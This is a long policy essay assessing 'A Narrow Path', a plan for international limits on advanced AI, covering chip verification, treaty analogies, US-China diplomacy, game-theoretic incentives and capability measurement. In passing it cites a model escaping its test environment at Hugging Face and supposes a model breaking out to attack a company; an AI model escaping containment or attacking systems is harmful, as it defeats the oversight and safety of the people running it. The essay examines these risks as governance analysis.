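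Inspectors could also check chips remotely. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends a small cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that returns the solution too slowly may be running work its owner has not reported. If 5% of the chips that Halden reported as idle were secretly in use, 60 puzzles would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. The auditor would learn nothing about the customer's data, but the method works only on chips the auditor knows about.

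The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, assesses which methods were practical in 2025. The scientists thought advance notice was technically feasible. Developers would report a large training run to their government or an international body, and cloud providers would confirm the report before supplying the chips. The scientists were much less confident about chips that report their own work. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

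Even by the most optimistic of those estimates, large-scale production of such chips would not begin until 2027, so governments would have to rely mainly on older methods in 2026.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and financial records | How many chips a country has bought | Ready, though smugglers can avoid it |
| Energy and satellite monitoring | Where the large data centres are | Ready for large sites |
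| On-site inspections | Whether hardware and logs match a country's reports | Ready if members admit the inspectors |
| Reports from cloud providers | Who is doing a large training run | Feasible, but governments must require it |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test on a secret model | Partly ready, but not secure against every government |
| Sealed power and network meters | How hard chips are working and how much they communicate | Can be added to existing hardware, but cannot reveal what the chips compute |
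| Chips that report their own work | The size of a training run and whether it has a licence | Not ready for use between rival countries |

Confidential computing is a feature of recent chips that protects data even while the chips are using it. With it, a developer could supply a secret model and an inspector a secret test, and both would learn only the score. Rival governments could also build and guard a neutral data centre together. The board suggested this for the most sensitive work, because even the location or size of a data centre can reveal military secrets.

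All these methods are better at showing how much computation someone used than what it was for. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a rival treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher (2025) said that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is particularly difficult. A data centre training a weather model and one training a general agent may use the same chips and similar amounts of electricity. The UN board adds that nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for another party.

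IASC could therefore enforce the compute limits fairly well with existing methods, but not the plan's ban on AIs that improve other AIs. Enforcing that ban would require access to laboratories' code and records, and probably employees willing to report violations. The UN board includes whistleblower protection among its verification methods, and the plan's international system would be much weaker without it.

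### How good is the nuclear analogy?

Miotti thinks the IAEA works "pretty well" and shows that rival countries can control a dangerous technology together. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread the benefits of nuclear energy while limiting the risk of weapons, according to the Fiker Institute (2025). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and must let the IAEA check their peaceful nuclear material. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is one reason, and another is that many countries relied on an ally's weapons for protection.

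Computing hardware is in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield notes that each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of chips to countries that refused inspection.

The NPT requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, may offer some of their civilian plants for inspection, but the treaty does not require it. IASC would most need to inspect those two countries, because they have the leading AI companies. The IAEA's experience in Japan or Brazil is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States or China would open its most valuable laboratories to inspectors.

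The IAEA also missed Iraq's work on a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, which Iraq carried out at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. Governments later wrote an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but accepting it is voluntary. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also cites Libya and Iran as evidence that the rules are not "self-enforcing".

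The nuclear powers have also not given up their own weapons. In April 2026, Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, warned that all of them were modernising their arsenals and some were expanding them. It said the lack of serious talks between the nuclear powers was increasing dissatisfaction among countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a few powerful members dominated GUARD while everyone else accepted limits.

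More importantly for *A Narrow Path*, nuclear safeguards can tolerate some failures that AI controls may not. The world has survived several countries secretly building nuclear weapons, because a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. Miotti says advanced AI is more like an adversary because it can act on its own. If he is right about superintelligence, a system that stopped all but one attempt to build it would still have failed. IASC would need a better record than the IAEA's, even though people can copy a trained AI model in minutes.

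### Biological weapons, cloning and the ozone layer

Miotti also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons worldwide. He acknowledges that some countries have broken it but notes that very few have used the weapons. The convention has no inspection body, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposed text. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with about 40,000 people. Western governments learned its scale only when scientists defected.

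The Phase 0 treaty would resemble this convention until IASC was working. That is worrying, although a large AI project is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. Better training methods will make dangerous AI projects harder to find, and the search could eventually become more like looking for a biological weapons programme than a nuclear one.

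His other example, human cloning, reflects a strong taboo more than a working international system. No US federal law bans reproductive cloning outright, and the United Nations declaration against it is not binding. Cloning a person also offers little profit and horrifies most people, whereas AI companies already earn billions from their products and many of their customers want better ones.

Hausenloy and colleagues preferred the example of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It succeeded partly because companies could switch to other chemicals and continue selling refrigerators. GUARD would try to provide a similar substitute, powerful AI that people can control. But nobody has invented it yet, so companies would have to accept the ban with no guarantee of a replacement.

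### Could GUARD work like CERN?

The comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, applies to GUARD, not IASC. According to Chatham House, European governments created CERN in 1954 after leading scientists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied for it. The governments signed a binding convention and pooled their money to build machines that no single European country could afford. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council. Science|Business calls CERN perhaps the most successful example of international scientific collaboration in history and cites its confirmation of the Higgs boson.

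The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a conference in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The phrase now covers very different projects, such as a possible shared European laboratory that would compete with American companies. That is close to the opposite of what Miotti wants.

CERN shows that countries can run an expensive laboratory together for decades, even if some of them were recently at war. It is a much weaker model for the rest of GUARD's work. CERN publishes its research, while GUARD would keep much of its own secret. No company had to give up a profitable business for CERN to succeed. CERN also lacks the monopoly that GUARD would have, and physicists at Fermilab in the United States competed with it for years.

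Money need not be the main obstacle. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a European version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, which is less than some technology companies now spend on data centres in a single year. GUARD could therefore struggle to keep up with companies if they were still racing, but it would have much less need to keep up if the compute limits held.

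One commenter on the summary of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions to its models, which might win over the industry and speed up the work. This would help pay for the laboratory, but GUARD would then have investors who wanted it to release stronger models quickly. Miotti proposed GUARD partly to remove that kind of pressure.

### Could the laboratory build what it is meant to prevent?

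One objection to GUARD is that it might create the superintelligence everyone else has agreed not to build. A commenter raised this objection against MAGIC in 2023, arguing that if nobody knows how to control such a system, it doesn't matter whether a company, an army or an international laboratory builds it. The commenter added that if crossing the compute limit is safe, countries will want to do so for their own important projects, and if it is dangerous, MAGIC should not do so either.

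The dilemma leaves out work that is safe only with strict precautions. For example, governments allow a few secure laboratories to study Ebola without letting every university do the same. GUARD might likewise use isolated computers to examine a model that would be dangerous on the open internet. The plan also gives GUARD the goal of building transformative AI under human control, not superintelligence. MAGIC's rule was to stop if it could not prove its models safe.

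These replies justify only a limited exemption for a laboratory. Biologists know enough about how Ebola spreads to design a laboratory that can contain it. Nobody knows what would contain a superintelligence, and the Hugging Face incident showed that even existing models can leave a test environment. Bilge's treaty is better here because it also sets a maximum for the joint laboratory. GUARD would need its own limit, and a body outside the laboratory should have to approve any increase.

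The commenter also argued that people will find it easier to accept a rule that nobody may cross a dangerous line than one that lets a supposedly more responsible group cross it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows some AI activities only under international supervision and only in countries that have joined. Those activities must stay far from superintelligence. This would give members an advantage without putting one laboratory closer to the danger than everybody else.

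### Would global control become authoritarian?

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker raised the fear that an international body with power over what everyone is allowed to build would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that people already accept such limits, since nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their backyard. He acknowledged a trade-off but argued that uncontrolled proliferation would lead to much more surveillance, because if every home had a technology as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, governments could prevent disaster only by watching every home.

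This answer is persuasive as long as the limits affect only large data centres, because an inspector who counts chips at Halden learns nothing about what anyone does at home. But if regulators had to lower the limits far enough to cover home computers, inspections would become much more intrusive, and Miotti's argument about surveillance would count against his own plan. Slowing the improvement of methods would therefore help protect privacy as well as safety.

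GUARD's members would share the most powerful AI in the world, and a government that gained control of the laboratory could use that AI against the others. Licence checks built into chips could create a similar danger, because whoever issued the keys could switch off another country's data centres. Member countries could reduce both risks by requiring several governments to approve important decisions, though this would also slow an emergency shutdown.

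Dividing authority among IASC, GUARD and national regulators offers some protection, but only if the same few governments do not control all of them. The plan would also need courts or another independent body to hear appeals from companies and countries. Otherwise, a government that wrongly lost access to chips could appeal only to the people who made the decision.

### Who would receive GUARD's discoveries?

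Docker asked Miotti to imagine Nigeria deciding whether to join. Nigeria would give up the chance to develop powerful AI on its own in return for a share of GUARD's results. But many of those results could be misused. Miotti's example was a more powerful AlphaFold, which could help researchers find new medicines but also help someone design a new disease. GUARD would release only research that it had proved safe, and might give some of it only to member governments.

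This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it does little to reassure Nigeria. The most valuable discoveries may often be the most dangerous, so GUARD would have a security reason to withhold them. Hausenloy and colleagues recognised the same conflict in MAGIC and suggested that many countries join the moratorium while only a small, selected group did the most advanced research. They expected the others to join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety.

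Even research into safer AI can be dangerous to share. Hausenloy and colleagues gave the example of a technique that lets a small model match a much larger one. MAGIC might develop it to rely less on models nobody understands, but a company could apply it to its largest model and make that model far more capable. They therefore wanted MAGIC to vet such research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

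GUARD could share the benefits by letting member countries use a model without giving them the model itself. Researchers in Lagos, for example, could ask GUARD to design a malaria drug and receive the result after a safety check. The treaty could guarantee each country a certain number of requests and require GUARD to explain any refusal. This would be much more useful than a general promise to share benefits, though Nigeria would still depend on a laboratory it did not control.

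Hausenloy and colleagues also cited TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, as a case in which poorer countries gained access to medicines that richer ones had developed. The history is less encouraging than they suggest, because TRIPS required most countries to grant patents on medicines. During the AIDS crisis, poorer countries had to fight for clear recognition of their right to override those patents, which they won in 2001, six years after the agreement took effect. A country considering joining GUARD would be safer having its rights written into the treaty before it signs.

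## Would the United States and China join, and would they comply?

Even a treaty that defined every limit well would fail if the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, refused to sign it or signed it and cheated. The geopolitical rivalry that Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* is meant to withstand is mostly between these two countries.

### Why ControlAI expects rivals to agree

Miotti answers the dominance doctrine by arguing that no country wins a race to build something it cannot control. This argument also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, developed the argument for ControlAI in 2026. They call superintelligence an "enemy from within" that could seize power from the government that allowed it, and conclude that a country gains by banning it even if no other country does.

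ControlAI also appeals to arms control, where enemies have made agreements and mostly kept them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, while each still had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. This is good evidence that rivals can agree to a treaty without trusting each other. But START took nine years to negotiate, according to the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and several of the forecasters who worry most about superintelligence expect it in less time than that.

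Without an agreement, ControlAI expects nuclear powers to resort to coercion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form this might take, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt by hacking its data centres or even bombing them. They hope this threat would deter the attempt. But before attacking, a government would need to know how close its rival was to succeeding, and a mistake could start a war. Even a government that preferred deterrence to a treaty would therefore have reason to want some of the treaty's inspections.

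A government that expects its own engineers to solve the control problem in time will still want superintelligence. The plan would also restrict AI just below superintelligence. ControlAI's argument is much weaker for these systems, which would be very useful to an army or an economy.

### Applying the plan to China

In June 2025, Apart Research and ControlAI held a short research competition to find weaknesses in A Narrow Path. One entrant examined whether Phase 0 would work in China's political system and later published the analysis as a blog post. The entrant found the plan's logic clear but thought it assumed too much: independent regulators, loyal local officials, companies that police themselves, and governments whose interests stay the same.

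The plan's regulators could stop a training run or dissolve a company. The critic doubts that a Chinese agency could use such powers against the wishes of the Communist Party or of a company it favoured. China tried to regulate its power sector independently in the early 2000s and failed. In 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, just after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulation. The critic attributes the decision to pressure from the central authorities. The Chinese agencies that now regulate AI enforce their rules in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities. The critic imagines an AI regulator that starts out strict but then overlooks an under-reported training run, and later a suspiciously poor test result, until a laboratory is close to superintelligence.

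More encouragingly, the Ant case also shows that Beijing can stop a powerful company very quickly when it wants to. The authorities halted one of the largest share sales in history ten days after Ma's speech. But other countries could not rely on Beijing to remain willing to act.

The critic would therefore ask for competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry offers a precedent, since IAEA inspectors work there alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which plants to open to inspectors.

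Local officials might also ignore a sincere order from Beijing. China's 2013–2017 national plan against air pollution depended on provincial leaders whose careers benefited from economic growth. Officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. The critic thinks local officials could protect AI companies in a similar way, for example in Anhui province, where the speech technology company iFlytek is based, or in Guizhou, which has many cloud computing centres.

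The critic suggests that an international body offer local offices equipment, training and standard procedures, which would also let it see what they were doing without accusing anyone. The critic also considers more central control, but is unsure about it because it conflicts with the usual principles of independent regulation. The pollution comparison probably exaggerates the problem at first, because thousands of factories pollute the air, while so few sites can do the largest training runs that a central team could visit them all. The comparison would fit better if regulators had to lower the compute limits and inspect much smaller sites.

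Licensing also relies on companies to keep honest records. The critic cites as a counterexample Pinduoduo, a Chinese online retailer whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Its internal oversight bodies lacked both the independence and the technical skill to prevent this. A laboratory with equally weak oversight could keep part of its work off the official record. The critic recommends verifiable records of training, security features in chips, and help from the Party committees that many technology companies already have. But Chinese data centres and chipmakers would have to install and operate the technical measures themselves.

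This objection applies to the plan generally at least as much as to China. The critic accepts that the problem could arise anywhere but thinks fierce competition and weaker legal liability make it more likely in China. OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident to the European AI Office suggests that American companies are not much more reliable.

The most serious of the four problems is that a government might sign sincerely and later change its mind. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became more important to it, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe when it conflicted with Russian aims in the region. The critic uses a payoff grid to compare countries that depend on foreign chips with countries that do not. The reasoning behind it is roughly this:

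| Country | If it complies | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on foreign chips | Keeps its access to chips and foreign markets, and its reputation | Risks losing all of them |
| Makes its own chips | Gives up a possible lead in AI | Loses little, especially if enforcement is weak or slow |

China depends on foreign chips for its most advanced work but is trying to replace them with its own. If it succeeds, which might happen well within 20 years, it will have less reason to comply. American companies still rely on TSMC in Taiwan, so the critic is only partly right to count the United States as already self-sufficient.

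A Narrow Path doesn't address defection by governments until Phase 1, when the treaty already exists. The critic wants rewards and penalties from the start. A country that left would face sanctions, while one that stayed could receive advanced chips with built-in licence checks, a senior role in GUARD and exclusive use of the best safety-tested models. Members could also promise early on to share the wealth from any safe and highly profitable AI.

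In the entry that Longterm Wiki summarises, Giftson similarly concluded that states needed more incentives to sign. A reviewer for the sprint agreed that Phase 0 lacked them. Giftson also wanted oversight to start in the chip factories and criticised the plan for not preparing for rare and extreme events. He acknowledged that even his own recommendations would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

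Bilge and Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave the China critic feedback on a draft. Leahy and Alfour's article for ControlAI comes closest to a public answer. It explains how an agreement could start and how its members could punish anyone who broke it.

### What would the United States give up?

The China critic suspected that the United States and its AI companies might be a bigger obstacle than China. The country in the lead gives up more by stopping. American companies have the best models and far more computing power, and a long halt would give China time to improve its chips.

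By late 2026, the best Chinese models were only months behind the best ones American companies had released. ControlAI says this is partly because Chinese developers can use the public versions of American models to train their own. If AI starts doing most AI research, a few months could bring as much progress as several years do now, so even a short lead could be a lot to give up. A president who believed this would be least willing to stop at that point, which is when ControlAI thinks stopping would be most urgent.

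The American lead in hardware looks more secure. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with former State Department official Chris McGuire, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. It disputes Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in making chips.

Washington has nevertheless relaxed its restrictions and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip. Supporters say this will keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026), expects China to buy the chips while it can, use them to train competing models, and drop Nvidia once Huawei's chips are good enough. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a similar policy. Chinese officials reportedly told laboratories to run their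 models on Chinese chips, while considering H200s for advanced research. They had not yet approved any imports.

These sales are a problem for the plan whichever side is right about dependence. The threat to cut off chips is one of the few penalties that could seriously hurt China, and each delivery weakens it, because chips that have already arrived will keep working for years under an embargo.

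American policy in 2025 pointed away from any agreement to slow AI development. According to a Chinese account from Fudan University, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July his administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, a title that expresses the idea ControlAI most wants governments to abandon.

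In 2026 the Trump administration restricted the sale of some models but did not stop companies from training better ones. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked it to go further and build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. But in September Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

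Even an American president who wanted a treaty might fail to deliver one. The Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and in 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Chinese officials therefore have as much reason as American officials to doubt that the other side would keep an agreement.

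### What have the two governments agreed so far?

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and nonbinding, but China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that it went further than anything the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years.

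Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

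Xi then came to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and meet again by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't show that the talks will cover the subject of A Narrow Path. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are otherwise nearly the same. Both say the governments will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel to tell each other about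 AI incidents.

The summit produced no limits on AI development. Mills quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". A few days later a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

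If an American model broke out of its test environment and attacked a Chinese company, as one did to Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning through the incident channel could prevent that. In mid-November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

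Later that month Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. At the same time, the United States was tightening its ban on Chinese companies. That timing may matter, because Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to limit AI as another attempt to hold China back.

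These agreements create regular meetings where officials could discuss restricting what companies may build and letting each country inspect the other's data centres, though none of the agreements does either. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would be a modest step towards the plan, and neither government would first have to accept ControlAI's premise about control.

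### Agreements that bind only when enough countries join

Leahy and Alfour propose that each country ban superintelligence without waiting for others. For its precursors, such as large data centres and today's most capable models, they propose international agreements that take effect only once a "critical mass" of countries has joined. Armies, scientists and companies use these precursors, so a country that restricted them on its own would become weaker.

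Simple game theory shows what this would achieve. Suppose the United States and China can each restrict their most powerful AI or race to improve it. The numbers in the table are invented and represent only how much each government likes each result, with the American score first.

| | China restricts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

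Both governments would rather restrict together than race together. But if China restricts, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restricting. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restricting. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by restricting.

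A conditional agreement lets the United States and China decide whether to sign before they decide whether to restrict AI development. If only one country signs, the agreement never takes effect and both continue to race.

| | China signs | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **United States refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Signing now carries no risk, and it brings a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if the other country signs too. Neither government has to hold back first and hope the other follows. This improves on a plan that begins with each country restraining its own companies.

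Once the agreement takes effect, however, the governments face the choices in the first table again. A country that races in secret gets 4 if its rival keeps its promise. The conditional start doesn't remove this incentive to cheat. The China critic's worry about chip supply applies to this stage, because the temptation may grow as a country depends less on others for chips.

ControlAI could reply that 4 is the wrong payoff for winning the race. If nobody can control superintelligence, winning might be worth 2 at most, and a country would then prefer to keep an agreement that its rival was keeping. Both would still want inspections, since a country that restricts while its rival races gets nothing. This reply is fair for superintelligence if both governments believe that nobody can control it, but it is less convincing for precursors. A government might cheat to get better cyberweapons, for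 example, without intending to build something it could not control.

A Narrow Path does not say how many countries make a critical mass, or which ones. If the agreement required any fifty countries to join, it could take effect without any country that trains advanced models. If it required the United States and China to join, either could block it. The treaty banning nuclear tests has this second problem. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, neither of which has ratified it, and after 30 years it is still not in force.

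The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises, would instead have governments pause AI development when their AI safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable. Governments might find this easier to sign because it would require little of them until then. But they could argue for months about whether the risk was unacceptable, and each would have a reason to pressure its own institute.

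### Could sanctions prevent cheating?

Sanctions reduce what a country can gain by cheating. In the first table, cheating brings one extra point. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching the cheater, and the penalty is *S* points, cheating leaves a country worse off on average once *p* × *S* is greater than 1. The penalty must be more than 2 points if the chance of being caught is one in two, and more than 10 if it is one in ten. Good inspection therefore allows much milder penalties. The calculation assumes that the other members can still punish the cheater when they find out, which might not be true if the cheater has already gained a decisive military advantage.

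ControlAI suggests export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size. It also suggests sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economy, or that let general-purpose AI into their military command systems. The penalty for automation is surprising because in 2024 Miotti expected AI to take over most human labour even under the halt. Governments would need to decide how much automation is too much, and no country is likely to accept an undefined limit on its economic growth.

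These penalties could work well against a small country, which would struggle to replace imported advanced chips. They would be much harder to use against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. American allies could in theory punish the United States by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips, but they depend on it for their defence. Companies also find ways around trade barriers. China Focus says American governments of both parties used tariffs and export controls to pull American firms out of China, but most of the firms rerouted their trade instead of leaving.

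If sanctions failed, members might use force. Leahy and Alfour want governments to recognise a right of self-defence against countries that pursue superintelligence. MIRI's separate draft treaty, according to its *Summary*, would more specifically recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods were ineffective. Signatories would not have to enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but they would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against those countries.

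This weakens ControlAI's argument that a treaty is the alternative to coercion between nuclear powers, because the treaty would rely on the same threat. The threat would be less dangerous in one respect, because governments with inspectors would have better evidence before they acted, and a country under suspicion could clear itself by opening its data centres. But China and the United States both know that few governments would bomb a data centre in either country, even with excellent evidence.

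### Plan A and the determined United States

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a rival strategy called Plan A as part of its *AI 2040* scenario. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal, in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that Plan A assumes a wise and determined United States. It therefore does not try to show that Washington would want such a deal. In the scenario, all other countries behave realistically, which includes cheating when they would benefit. China agrees partly because it shares American fears about AI, and partly because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie.

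Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% for a secret military project, the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Unlike the halt proposed in A Narrow Path, Plan A would let companies continue to build better models under a ceiling that both countries raised together. According to 80,000 Hours, each government would supervise its own companies and the others would check the results, without a single global regulator.

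Kokotajlo wants a more direct deterrent to later defection than sanctions. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since it was made. China could hold a switch that disabled new American data centres, and the United States one for new Chinese data centres. Another option is for each country to build near its rival, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without killing anyone or starting a world war. A government would then have much less to gain by breaking the agreement. But disabling or destroying the chips would not erase any better training methods that researchers had developed. And an American president would have to give China the power to disable data centres that American companies had spent billions on.

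Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He thinks Plan A treats a shared interest as a bargain that both sides would accept. An enforced tie appeals to Beijing but repels Washington because China is behind. A Narrow Path has the same problem, because its halt also depends on a willing United States, although Plan A at least states the assumption openly.

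The group behind Plan A does not expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction, and Friedman notes that its authors individually put its chances at between 3% and 15%. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Past arms control agreements give them grounds for caution. START and its successor lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the successor in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. Plan A therefore aims to use the time the agreement provides within a decade or two, before it fails.

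If the risk stayed the same in a second decade, an agreement like Plan A would have about a 27% chance of lasting 20 years without serious damage. Under A Narrow Path, members would have less reason than under Plan A to fear that a rival was using ever more powerful AI against them, which might help the agreement last. But they would also have fewer new products and discoveries to show voters and companies in return for their restraint.

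## What is the last phase for, and when could the limits be lifted?

Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path*, Flourishing, would have to give people transformative AI in return for that restraint. Researchers would base this AI on a theory that predicts what a system can do before anyone builds it.

### What transformative AI would do

*A Narrow Path* describes a future in which people end disease and extreme poverty, have almost limitless energy and travel through space. Miotti gave a more concrete example in the Future of Life Institute interview, a more powerful version of AlphaFold that would cover most of chemistry and biology. A chemist could ask it for a molecule that blocks a certain virus, and it would propose one without having any plans of its own.

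Transformative AI would remain a tool, unlike a superintelligence. But Miotti also wants it to automate any work that people choose to hand over, which takes a much wider range of abilities than AlphaFold's. *Keep the Future Human* suggests combining several AI components with ordinary software to get that range. No component would come close to general intelligence, and people could follow what the components pass to each other. In a drug company, one model might propose molecules and another predict their side effects, while a chemist decides which ones to test.

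This would make the system easier to inspect, but not necessarily less powerful. If the combined system could do AI research as well as a person, it would be in what Miotti calls the danger territory, however many parts it had.

Miotti expects serious problems even if all three phases succeed. Whoever controls transformative AI could gain enormous economic and military power, which is one reason he wants GUARD to share the benefits. Societies would also have to decide what not to automate, and he would want political leaders to remain human. He doubts that superintelligence would settle such questions, because people want incompatible things. Only one person can be the best at something, and some people want others to suffer.

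### Measuring intelligence like temperature

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. People can tell that a flower is more intelligent than a rock, and a mouse more intelligent than a flower, but nobody can say whether a given AI is at the level of a cat or a dog. He thinks intelligence is a physical phenomenon that scientists can learn to measure, as they did with temperature.

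People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable because lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. A liquid that expands in a glass tube shows more reliably which of two things is hotter. In the eighteenth century, instrument makers marked their tubes at fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, so that people in different cities could compare readings.

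Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, so two thermometers that agree at both fixed points can still disagree between them, and neither is obviously right. In 1848, more than 120 years after Fahrenheit introduced his scale, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to propose a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid.

A Narrow Path allows 20 years for the whole plan, so the comparison with thermometers is less encouraging than Miotti suggests. But thermometers were useful long before Kelvin, and a regulator could also use an imperfect measure of intelligence. Miotti's proposed test against remote workers, such as whether an AI can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job, could supply fixed points for that measure.

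Even a rough measure of a model's capabilities would let regulators do things that a compute threshold can't. Tern's application for a training licence covers how much computation the company will use, but not what the model will be able to do. With a reliable measure, inspectors could test the model during training and stop once it reached an agreed level. They could also catch a small model that had become dangerous through better methods or distillation, and leave a huge weather model alone. To refuse permission before training begins, the regulator would also need a theory that predicts capabilities, because there would be no model to measure yet.

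### How far has measurement come?

By late 2026, researchers could rank AI models fairly well but couldn't say how much more capable one was than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the main attempts to measure this and concludes that none provides a scale on which each step means the same increase in capability.

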